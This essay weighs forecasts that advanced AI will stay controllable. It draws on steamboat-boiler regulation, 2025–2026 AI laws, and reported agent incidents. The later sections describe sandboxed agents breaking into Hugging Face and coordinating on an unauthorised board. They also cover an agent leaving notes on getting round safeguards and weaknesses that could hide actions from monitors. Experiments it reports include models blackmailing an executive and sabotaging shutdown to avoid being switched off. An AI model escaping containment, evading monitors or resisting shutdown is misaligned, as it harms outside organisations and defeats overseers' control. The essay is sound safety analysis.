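Congress tried again in 1852. Seven boiler explosions had killed more than 700 people in the previous eight months, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Steamboat Act of 1852*. The new law created a board of experts that could make rules. Government inspectors, whom the owners no longer paid, tested every passenger steamer's boilers each year at one and a half times their working pressure. They also licensed pilots and engineers. The law denied papers to any passenger steamer without proper fire precautions.

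Official figures put the deaths at 1,571 in the five years before the law and 315, on the western rivers, in the five years after. Mashaw warns that the first number came from newspapers, which almost certainly exaggerated. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, used more careful records from the western rivers, where most of the explosions happened. Multiplying their yearly death rates by their estimates of traffic gives the totals below. (A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.)

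| Years | Deaths in boiler explosions | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1834–1838, before the first law | 634 | 27 |
| 1839–1843, after the first law | 316 | 8 |
| 1848–1852, before the second law | 899 | 11 |
| 1853–1857, after the second law | 232 | 2 |

These data imply about 240 deaths in the whole of 1852, so the encyclopedia's 700 looks too high, unless it includes disasters elsewhere.

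Deaths halved after the first law, but they would probably have fallen anyway, because Congress had acted after an unusually bad year and travel had long been getting safer. Between 1825 and 1851, explosions per person-mile fell by more than 90% as builders improved their boilers and pumps. After allowing for this trend, Langlois and colleagues could detect no effect of the 1838 law. Their estimate for the 1852 law implies about 65% fewer explosions per person-mile than without it. They also repeated the analysis as if the 1852 law had passed in other years. Earlier dates showed no significant effect and later dates showed a weaker one, which makes coincidence less likely.

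Regulation did eventually make steamboats much safer, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the law that worked came 36 years after the first deadly explosion and 28 years after Congress first considered acting. One historian estimated that explosions had killed about 3,270 Americans by 1848. On the western rivers alone, about 1,560 people died between 1839 and 1852, when an earlier, ineffective safety law was in force.

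### What the delay depended on

The country could take 36 years because boilers usually exploded at or near a dock, often in front of a crowd, and the victims sometimes had powerful friends. John Brockmann reproduces an 1838 reaction to the loss of another steamboat, in which the writer noticed that Southern members of Congress looked "sad and solemn" because they had known people on board.

It was also obvious that burst boilers had killed the passengers, though engineers argued for decades about why the boilers burst.

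Mike Konczal cites an 1848 count of 233 burst boilers and similar breakdowns. Every explosion, however horrible, left the country intact and able to try something else. Congress even had time to pass a bad law, watch it fail for 14 years and write a better one.

Governments did less when the accidents were less dramatic. Mashaw notes that a boiler explosion in a factory or on a railway rarely killed as many people as one on a steamboat. In Britain, boilers on land killed many people and prompted several inquiries, yet the government never set up regular inspections. Bartrip (1980), in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, uses this case to counter historians' habit of studying successful reforms and neglecting failed ones.

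The list of precedents in "AI as Normal Technology" has the same bias. All five are industries that governments ended up regulating, so the list can't be used to estimate how often governments succeed. To estimate that, someone would have to select industries where competition was eroding safety, without knowing the outcomes, and then count the successes.

The steamboat regulators also had the advantage of working with a technology that was changing little. By the end of the 1830s the western steamboat engine had reached its mature design, and later changes mostly made it more powerful. The inspectors of 1852 were therefore testing a kind of machine that engineers had known for more than a decade. If legislators take 14 years to correct a mistake in a law about AI, the systems it was written for will no longer be in use.

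### Self-driving cars and social media

Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss two recent cases, one encouraging and one not.

Self-driving cars are the encouraging case. Waymo, which is known for its caution, has the best safety results and leads the market. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety. Tesla, which critics accuse of using its customers as test drivers, faces lawsuits and regulators' scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped companies succeed commercially, and that the threat of losing a licence kept them from neglecting it. That seems right about Cruise, but four companies are a small sample, and they admit it isn't clear yet how much Tesla's approach will hurt the company.

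Social media is the discouraging case. People blame AI-curated feeds for many social harms, but TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely on them more, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the difference partly by how easily harm can be traced to its cause. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and the company's reputation suffers at once, while researchers still disagree about what harm social media does. Societies have also had a century to develop road safety standards, and in the early decades hardly anyone expected car makers to be responsible for safety.

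They conclude that some uses of AI will be like transport and others like social media, so they want governments to collect evidence early. This is sensible, but it makes the forecast conditional. Institutions will adapt in time where people can see the harm and trace it to a company. The two sides disagree about whether AI's worst failures will be that easy to see and trace.

### Armies and rival countries

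Narayanan and Kapoor expect no similar race between countries. They argue that if a government lets companies deploy unsafe AI, most of the accidents will happen in that country, so the government has good reason to be careful. They compare AI to nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because the people near a badly run power station were the ones in danger.

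This argument only works if the accidents are local. Fallout from Chernobyl crossed much of Europe, and software crosses borders more easily. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The harm doesn't seem to have been great, but it reached organisations that had no say in how OpenAI ran its experiments.

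The comparison also leaves out nuclear weapons, the nuclear technology that could destroy a civilisation. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that military AI is worrying, but their forecast excludes it. That is reasonable in an essay about the economy but a serious gap in a forecast about catastrophe, because the total risk is at least as large as the risk from military AI alone. Someone could accept everything they say about civilian AI and still think a disaster likely.

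Their remedy also works worst for military AI, which they leave out. An army has no customers to lose, secrecy makes it hard for victims to learn what happened, and a government at war may decide that the risk is worth taking. Military AI also can't be cleanly separated from civilian AI, because armed forces buy from the same companies as everyone else. The law firm WilmerHale predicts in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) that Congress will investigate how the Department of War's relationships with the leading AI developers have affected its purchases.

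### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence that institutions are adapting comes from American states. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish their safety measures and promptly report safety and security incidents. *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes this law and similar ones in California and Illinois as a de facto national standard.

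On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law. It appears to be the first state team that works only on AI, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). A few states have also sued, or are considering suing, over AI agents that broke into other organisations' websites, generally under ordinary consumer protection law. These lawsuits are close to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, since they make companies pay for harm to others.

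Europe's record is mixed. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. But a month earlier the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor had cited those duties as an example of how regulators limit how fast AI spreads.

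The American federal government has moved quickly but erratically. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government early access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order*. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, according to *New AI Executive Order*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block. Yet in the same month the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, Fable and Mythos, from public access. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that criticises the administration's secrecy, calls the result de facto licensing without explicit authority from Congress. In mid-October the government still hadn't published the framework for reviewing models (Conner 2026, *The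 Many Open Questions*).

This shows that a government can stop the release of a model within weeks, much faster than governments ever acted on steamboats. But companies can't build to a safety standard they aren't allowed to read, and the next president could abandon an unpublished policy without telling anyone.

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The Justice Department cited the accord in guidance to companies on 3 December, so it may gain some indirect influence on prosecutors. But the department also said in the guidance that it won't be a "general regulator" of AI, according to Smalley (2026), *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*. In November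 the department had announced an AI task force, whose work includes coordinating prosecutions and advising on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

Congress may do more. Democrats won both chambers in November, after candidates from both parties campaigned on concerns about AI. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on how to reduce large-scale risks, thinks an AI safety bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. But the president could veto it. *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, by Wiblin, explains that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, far more than the Democrats have. Wiblin expects more from narrower measures that Republicans also support, such as making companies protect their models from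 theft.

Overall, institutions are responding faster to AI than they did to steamboats. Several states have passed laws about the most capable models within about four years of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. These laws mostly require companies to disclose and report information, which helps because regulators need to know about accidents before they can prevent them. Steamboat inspectors relied on accident reports too, but they also tested boilers and could order owners to fix them. No American regulator has a comparable published test that a new AI model must pass.

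### What the companies did

The companies also stopped some of their own work in 2026. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported OpenAI's announcement that month that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked another company. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. OpenAI paused training again in September, when one of its research models gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October after tightening its security.

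These pauses are better evidence of adaptation than promises, because the companies gave something up to make them. But the pauses were short, and the companies themselves decided when to stop and restart. OpenAI's first pause didn't prevent the incident that led to the second. In October two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, disclosed several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the groups hadn't verified this.

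In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). This is a clear example of the race that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, in which a company is reluctant to invest in safety because its rivals might not. They could fairly answer that such races are why they want regulation. But Anthropic's pledge was about developing AI, and they say they are less concerned about races in development than in deployment.

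### From repeated harm to irreversible harm

The forecast extrapolates from institutions that learned after repeated harm to institutions that must act before irreversible harm occurs. Suppose institutions need *n* serious failures before they fix a problem, and each failure has the same chance *q* of being irreversible. Then the chance of surviving long enough to learn is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls as *n* or *q* rises.

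For steamboats *q* was zero, so the country could survive any number of explosions. If *q* were 1%, a society that needed 230 failures to adapt would have a 10% chance of surviving them, while one that needed five would have a 95% chance. These numbers are invented, and in reality *q* would probably rise as AI systems became more capable. An optimist needs either *n* or *q* to be small, but the precedents are evidence only about *n*. We can't use them to estimate how likely an AI failure is to be irreversible, because none of the industries on the list could have ended civilisation.

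Making companies pay for harm also stops working when the harm is large enough. Langlois and colleagues think that few people sued after steamboat explosions partly because many owners were too poor to pay. No company could pay for a civilisational catastrophe. The most it can lose is everything it has, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to avoid such a catastrophe than to avoid a harm just large enough to bankrupt it. Narayanan and Kapoor see part of this problem. They concede that a powerful enough company "might take down civilization with it", and that its going out of business afterwards would be little consolation. Their answer is to prevent any company from becoming that powerful, and to make society more resilient.

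They also have a good reply about *n*, which is that nobody has to wait for a catastrophe because people are already reacting to smaller cases of AI misbehavior. OpenAI stopped training after fewer than 230 incidents, and state attorneys general used existing laws against break-ins by AI agents. Regulators also sometimes act before many people have been harmed, as Narayanan and Kapoor think American officials did with self-driving cars.

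I think this reply succeeds in part, and the events of 2026 make it stronger than it was when they published their essay.

However, the warnings help only if the dangerous failures resemble the small ones and people can still see them coming. Unlike a boiler, an AI agent could actively evade inspection. If it did, it might cause fewer visible incidents as it became more dangerous, and regulators who waited for the next warning would mistake the decline for progress.

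## The forecast that advanced AI will stay controllable

Narayanan and Kapoor would address the worry that AI agents will evade inspection by limiting what the agents can do, whatever their aims. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe the danger in three steps: AI systems become more capable, their capabilities bring them power, and with enough power they escape human control. People who fear superintelligence mostly expect very capable systems to end up powerful, so they concentrate on giving those systems the right aims, which researchers call alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep capable systems from getting much power.

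Forecasters who expect advanced AI to stay controllable take most of their tools from ordinary engineering. Cybersecurity teams give each program only the access it needs for its task, a rule known as least privilege. An AI system can have a circuit breaker that stops it when it crosses a safety threshold, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. Designers can make its actions reversible, or have a simpler and more reliable AI system check what a more capable one proposes to do.

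Narayanan and Kapoor want people to audit AI systems before release, monitor them afterwards and step in when something looks wrong. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of this work. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would end up approving everything without really checking it, or the firm would lose business to a rival that skipped the step.

### The four premises

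Their case that control will be enough comes down to four premises:

1. An AI system has to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone gives it consequential ones.
2. Badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using, so it fails commercially.
3. Defences outside the AI system limit the damage it can do.
4. AI helps people detect deception by AI, so the overseers improve along with the systems they oversee.

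Narayanan and Kapoor write that the control problem is much more tractable if AI doesn't become meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. Their claim in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that control without alignment isn't especially hard depends on this condition.

The premise about minor tasks fairly describes how careful organisations behave. A hospital would try a new system on paperwork before letting it choose treatments, and a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at the paperwork. But a good record on paperwork is reassuring only if a dangerous system would have done worse.

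Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new system has dangerous aims. If a dangerous system would fail a safety trial nine times in ten, and a safe one would always pass, then a pass lowers the probability to about 2%. But if a dangerous system could tell that it was on trial, and behaved well until the stakes were higher, it would always pass too, and the probability would stay at 20%. The forecast that advanced AI will stay controllable extrapolates from systems that behave much the same in trials and in real work to systems that may not.

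Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that developers have already seen some deception in leading models. They call deception an engineering problem, though an important one.

The commercial premise is most convincing for mistakes that the buyer notices. If a customer service agent promises refunds that nobody is entitled to, the company using it loses money at once. But a system that does excellent work for three years and then causes a disaster will look like a good product until it fails. Commercial incentives can also weaken control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to be constantly tempted to remove human checkpoints and let AI do larger tasks from start to finish. They think the added danger will discourage firms from going too far, and they want regulation to help.

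Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate outside defences mainly with phishing, in which criminals send fake emails to steal passwords. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so it makes more sense to scan incoming mail, have browsers block malicious websites and train staff to be suspicious than to rely on the model. People developed these defences over decades against human criminals, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to help against misaligned AI as well.

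Several imperfect defences can work very well together if they fail independently. Suppose three defences each stop 90% of attacks. If their failures are independent, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, one in ten does. An ordinary malfunction will seldom hit a weakness that all three share, but a capable attacker would look for one. How well the defences work together therefore depends heavily on whether the AI system is malfunctioning or attacking.

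Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the overseers of an AI system have advantages that most defenders lack. They can examine its internal workings and use other AI systems to check on it. But those other systems have to be both competent and trustworthy. A company that suspects its most capable model has to either check it with a weaker one or trust it anyway. Using a weaker model is probably fine when the gap in capability is small, but nobody has tried it when the gap is very large.

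All four premises rely on extrapolating from evidence about systems that are weaker overall than their overseers to systems that may be stronger.

An AI system can be far better than people at something and still be easy to control. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a person who plays alongside a chess program can hardly do better than follow its advice, but nobody has trouble controlling the program, because all it can do is choose moves. Control becomes harder if a system is better than people at the skills that control depends on, such as finding flaws in software, concealing its activity and persuading people. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they're wrong about that, AI will be harder to control even if they're right about nearly everything else.

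### Mossad and the locked door

Alexander, in his reply for the AI Futures Project, accepts part of this argument. He thinks control is invaluable early on, while AI is close to human level, because it gives people time to find something better. In his group's own scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to muddle through. He also agrees that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but he doesn't think it will.

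To explain why control would then fail, he borrows a joke from James Mickens, who divided the threats to anyone's computer into Mossad (the Israeli intelligence service) and everyone else. A good password will probably protect you from everyone else, but nothing you do will help against Mossad.

Alexander says that in ordinary cybersecurity you can make some simplifying assumptions. You know for certain that some things, such as your spam filter, are on your side. Your enemies won't spend a government's resources on you in particular. A hacker may evade the police for a while, but he won't overthrow the legal system that protects you. Spy agencies can't rely on all of these assumptions. The CIA presumably has excellent computer security, but it still has to worry about whether its employees are working for Russia. A hostile superintelligence would break all three assumptions, so Alexander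 thinks the only good plan is to avoid having one as an enemy, which requires alignment.

The analogy is a good argument against relying on control alone, but it doesn't much support relying on alignment alone. Spy agencies vet their officers for loyalty and also apply the principle of least privilege, restricting what each officer can see.

Mossad also has money, staff and the backing of a state. Narayanan and Kapoor propose to keep AI systems from getting such resources, so comparing AI to Mossad assumes that their proposal has failed. Alexander expects it to fail because he thinks AI will improve itself until it can get what it lacks. His espionage argument is therefore no stronger than his forecast of self-improvement.

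Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point, but their guide contains a general reply. They say that many of the limits on an AI system's power are, and should be, outside the system, so it can't overcome them simply by improving its own design. For example, getting better at mathematics doesn't give a model a bank account.

This argument is right about some limits and wrong about others. If a system has no network connection and no money, better reasoning doesn't supply them. But a monitoring program that judges whether actions look suspicious becomes less useful as the system gets better at making its actions look innocent, and a software barrier becomes less useful as the system gets better at finding bugs. In both cases, the system can get past the barrier without redesigning it.

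The most dependable limits also reduce an AI system's commercial value the most. A system without a network connection, money or access to anyone's files is very safe, but few customers would pay much for it. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### What the agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off outside systems. They reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, adds that they compromised a customer of a second company, Modal.

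METR was one of the outside groups that later examined OpenAI's systems. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. According to Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and carried on.

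OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected and contained an AI agent in its systems, but didn't know whose agent it was. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

Other laboratories had similar cases. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests since April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Malicious software from one of these models ran on 15 systems. Live in the Future (2026), a weekly news round-up, lists several more:

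- Meta said that one of its models had exploited another company's software after a mistake in the test's configuration gave the model internet access.
- The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran 122 hacking challenges. In ten of them agents took unauthorised action on the live internet, and most of those cases involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.
- One OpenAI agent left notes for future versions of itself about getting around the company's safeguards.

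None of this was a full escape. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents in the Hugging Face attack kept running on OpenAI's computers. They hadn't copied their weights, the numbers that make up a model, elsewhere, so OpenAI could stop them by switching off its own machines.

An agent that had copied itself elsewhere would be harder to stop. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, AI scientist Joshua Joseph explains that someone would have to trace the harm to the agent, find the hardware and whoever was responsible for it, and have a way to force a shutdown, possibly in a country that wouldn't cooperate. In July, the tracing alone wasn't finished until a week after the attack ended, even though the company looking for the culprit owned the hardware.

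### Broken controls or unused ones

Branch thinks the incident destroyed the assumption that existing safety practices can contain the most advanced AI. A good deal of evidence supports this. The agents went undetected for days, and several laboratories had similar failures within a few months, so it wasn't just one company's bad luck. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes earlier warnings from two 2025 exercises in which participants acted out a loss of control at an AI laboratory. The exercises showed that monitoring lagged well behind what the models could do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for accidents that complex systems produce in normal operation.

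Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, denied that the real lesson was that AI had gone rogue, and blamed self-serving hype for steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* found little evidence that the agents were acting of their own volition. That may well be true, but it isn't very comforting, because a sandbox has to hold a program whether or not the program has volition, and the same article grants that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

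Narayanan and Kapoor argued in September that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI didn't use them (*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, AI as Normal Technology). They also think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis, that danger from AI grows gradually enough for people to notice and respond. The public learned of the agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did.

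By Branch's account, OpenAI had deliberately not enabled the safeguards that were supposed to contain the models. If so, the attack is weak evidence of how well those safeguards work, but strong evidence against another part of the forecast, the assumption that companies will use the safeguards they have. The harm to people whose systems the agents broke into is the same whether OpenAI's safeguards failed or OpenAI never switched them on.

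Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. They say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to the risks of developing and testing a model before its release. They now write that control is "not a solved problem" and will keep pace with more capable agents only if people invest enough in it. They remain cautiously optimistic and would still rather put the next dollar into control than into alignment. But a year earlier they didn't think control looked especially hard, and now their forecast depends on companies and governments adopting measures that are not yet in place.

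### How the premises fared

This year's evidence was most mixed for the premise about minor tasks. The premise assumes that the trial is safe, but in July the harm happened during the trial. The best evidence for the premise came two months later, when OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). OpenAI held back a system that had failed its trial, at some disadvantage to itself, as Narayanan and Kapoor said would happen.

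OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is less relevant to the harder case, a system that behaves well while it is being watched. The premise is in doubt only for such a system, and Astra misbehaved while OpenAI was watching. Withholding a model from the public also leaves it on the company's own computers, where the July agents were running.

The commercial premise, that the market punishes companies for bad control, held up less well. Hugging Face bore much of the harm, and OpenAI's customers had no faulty product to complain about. Narayanan and Kapoor want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do, and there would be little need for that if the market punished bad control by itself. The companies did pause some of their training, but under public scrutiny rather than because of lost sales.

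Outside defences did fairly well, since Hugging Face caught the intruder, though only after the agents were inside. Control depends directly on how good AI is at hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at it because they gave too little weight to how uneven AI's abilities are. This matters more than an ordinary forecasting error because AI could remain worse than people at most things and still become very hard to contain if it is good at hacking.

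The premise about detecting deception is the hardest to judge. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so people or other AI systems can read it and look for signs of trouble. OpenAI has reported that its newest model's reasoning became harder to monitor. If that continues, overseers will lose one of their best sources of evidence, and investigators will have more trouble working out afterwards what a group of agents was trying to do. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI progress helps with both deceiving and detecting, but it may not help with both equally.

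Detection should also have been easy in July. If a monitor notices only one bad action in twenty, and has a separate chance of noticing each, it will catch at least one of a hundred bad actions more than 99% of the time. But if a system needs to take only one bad action, the monitor will miss it 95% of the time. In July, hundreds of agents swapped tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI still took days to notice. This suggests that its monitoring was poor and could improve a lot with little effort. It also means that catching groups of agents that take many bad actions is weak evidence that anyone could catch a group that takes very few.

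### What each side should expect next

If containment is failing, better security settings will help only temporarily. Similar incidents will recur with each generation of models, take longer to discover and do more damage. Agents will also start doing things they haven't clearly done so far. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander asks whether a smarter version would have tried to cover its tracks after hacking its way to a good score, or resisted when OpenAI tried to turn it off. He cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that merely misbehaves, as in July, and a truly rogue one that has left its servers and is working to evade human control. On the pessimistic reading, more capable versions of the AI that misbehaved will go rogue.

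If instead carelessness caused most of the trouble in 2026, we should see fewer incidents relative to how much people use agents once companies adopt the precautions that OpenAI neglected. We should also see companies finding their own failures before the victims do. More capable agents should still be clumsy at hiding, or at least no better at it than monitors are at detecting it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it an open question whether public anger over the incidents will change how companies behave, and they call this a test of how useful their framework is.

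OpenAI's agents again gained some internet access in September, after the company had strengthened its controls, which supports the pessimists. But OpenAI caught this itself and the access was limited, which is roughly what optimists would expect from controls that are improving but not yet good.

Incident counts can't settle whether advanced AI will stay controllable, because they also depend on how many agents are running and how honestly companies report incidents. Testers would learn more by deliberately making agents misbehave in a sealed environment and measuring how much of the misbehaviour the monitors catch. Companies could repeat the test with every new model. If the monitors kept catching as large a share while the models became more capable, that would be the first real evidence that control of weaker systems carries over to stronger ones. It still wouldn't be conclusive, since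 testers can only imitate the kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of.

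## The forecast of catastrophic misalignment

Even if monitoring fails to keep up with more capable agents, a pessimist has to explain why the result would be a catastrophe rather than more break-ins like those of 2026. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives the most explicit explanation and assigns a probability to each step of the argument.

Carlsmith's argument starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. An agent that wants to cure a disease or win at the stock market can do more with money, computers and influence, and it can do nothing once someone switches it off. Carlsmith contrasts such an agent with radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup.

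With no past cases to count, Carlsmith has to make a forecast from mechanism, arguing that certain causes exist and would produce the outcome.

### Six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems, here called "advanced agents", with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand fairly accurately what gaining power would do for them. Each probability below is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

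| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build advanced agents at an affordable cost | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build advanced agents that won't seek power against their makers' intent than to build ones that will, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Damage: some deployed agents do seek power, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
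| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power ruins most of humanity's potential future | 95% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

He puts the probability that alignment is difficult at only 40% because an agent doesn't need perfect aims to be safe. It only has to avoid seeking power in the situations it actually encounters, and its developers can influence those situations. He thinks training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. But he expects developers to choose systems by how they behave, without directly controlling or understanding their aims.

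A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects a good number of smaller accidents before anything that expensive, so the damage premise can come true only if people respond to them badly. He sees a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage and the end of human control. But if damage did reach a trillion dollars, people would already have failed several times to correct the problem.

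### How the total moves

Changing one or two of the premises changes the total a lot.

| Change to Carlsmith's original numbers | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Feasibility is certain | 7.9% |
| Feasibility and incentives are both certain | 9.9% |
| Alignment difficulty rises to 80% | 10.3% |
| Alignment difficulty and disempowerment both rise to 80% | 20.6% |
| Alignment difficulty falls to 10% | 1.3% |
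| Alignment difficulty and disempowerment both fall to 10% | 0.3% |

The highest total in the table is 64 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from two premises with very little data behind them. Carlsmith got totals from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for all the premises. He admits his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. This is more or less what Narayanan and Kapoor meant by feelings dressed up as numbers, and Carlsmith hardly disputes it. He calls his estimate highly unstable and says he gives numbers mainly so that people can see where they disagree.

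Fast progress toward better and more profitable AI systems makes the table's premises about feasibility and incentives more likely, but even if both were certain, the total would be just under 10%. A much higher total would require more pessimism about alignment, or about how people will respond when it fails.

### What anyone has observed

The claims about feasibility and incentives have held up well since 2021, given that many large firms now use agents and some agents can hack well. It is debatable whether any current system meets Carlsmith's full definition. The best evidence that models understand their own position comes from experiments in which some have reasoned about being replaced or retrained.

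The evidence on alignment difficulty is weaker. Real agents went beyond their authorised tasks in 2026, which shows that current training leaves some unintended behaviour. But the premise is about the relative difficulty of building two kinds of advanced agent, which nobody has measured. There is also little evidence outside experiments of the most worrying case, an agent that behaves well in order to be deployed and then misbehaves.

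AI agents in real use have gained access that nobody gave them, which is a minor form of power. In experiments, models have gone further and tried to avoid being shut down. No publicly known incident has caused anywhere near the trillion dollars of damage specified in the damage premise.

Nobody has observed disempowerment on any scale, and no experiment could safely produce it. Whether it would be a catastrophe is partly a question of values, which observation can't settle. Someone who expects AI systems to create a wonderful future after taking over could accept every premise but the last.

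The extrapolation therefore comes in the middle of the chain, where the forecast moves from agents that break rules during a task to agents that keep seeking power, on a huge scale, against people trying to stop them.

### Blackmail, shutdown and covert rule-breaking

Researchers have tried to fill part of this gap by putting models in situations where misbehaviour would work to their advantage. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues let 16 models from several companies handle the email of a fictional firm. In one test, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

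The main criticism is that the researchers built the situation to produce this result. The model had few other ways to save itself, and the affair was revealed so conveniently that a model trained on novels might have predicted what came next. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged both problems and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. They also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it concluded that it was in a test. If those conclusions reflect what drove its behaviour, some safety tests will make models look safer than they are.

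Palisade Research, a non-profit group, studied shutdown more directly in 2025. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the model was confused about which instruction mattered more. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) they told it that the shutdown took priority over the maths, and the sabotage disappeared. Palisade then tested more models with clearer instructions, and reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) that some still interfered, in one case in 97% of runs. Even so, a model that wants to finish its maths is a long way from one that wants to survive. (Instrumental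 convergence only needs the maths, since staying on is useful for finishing it.)

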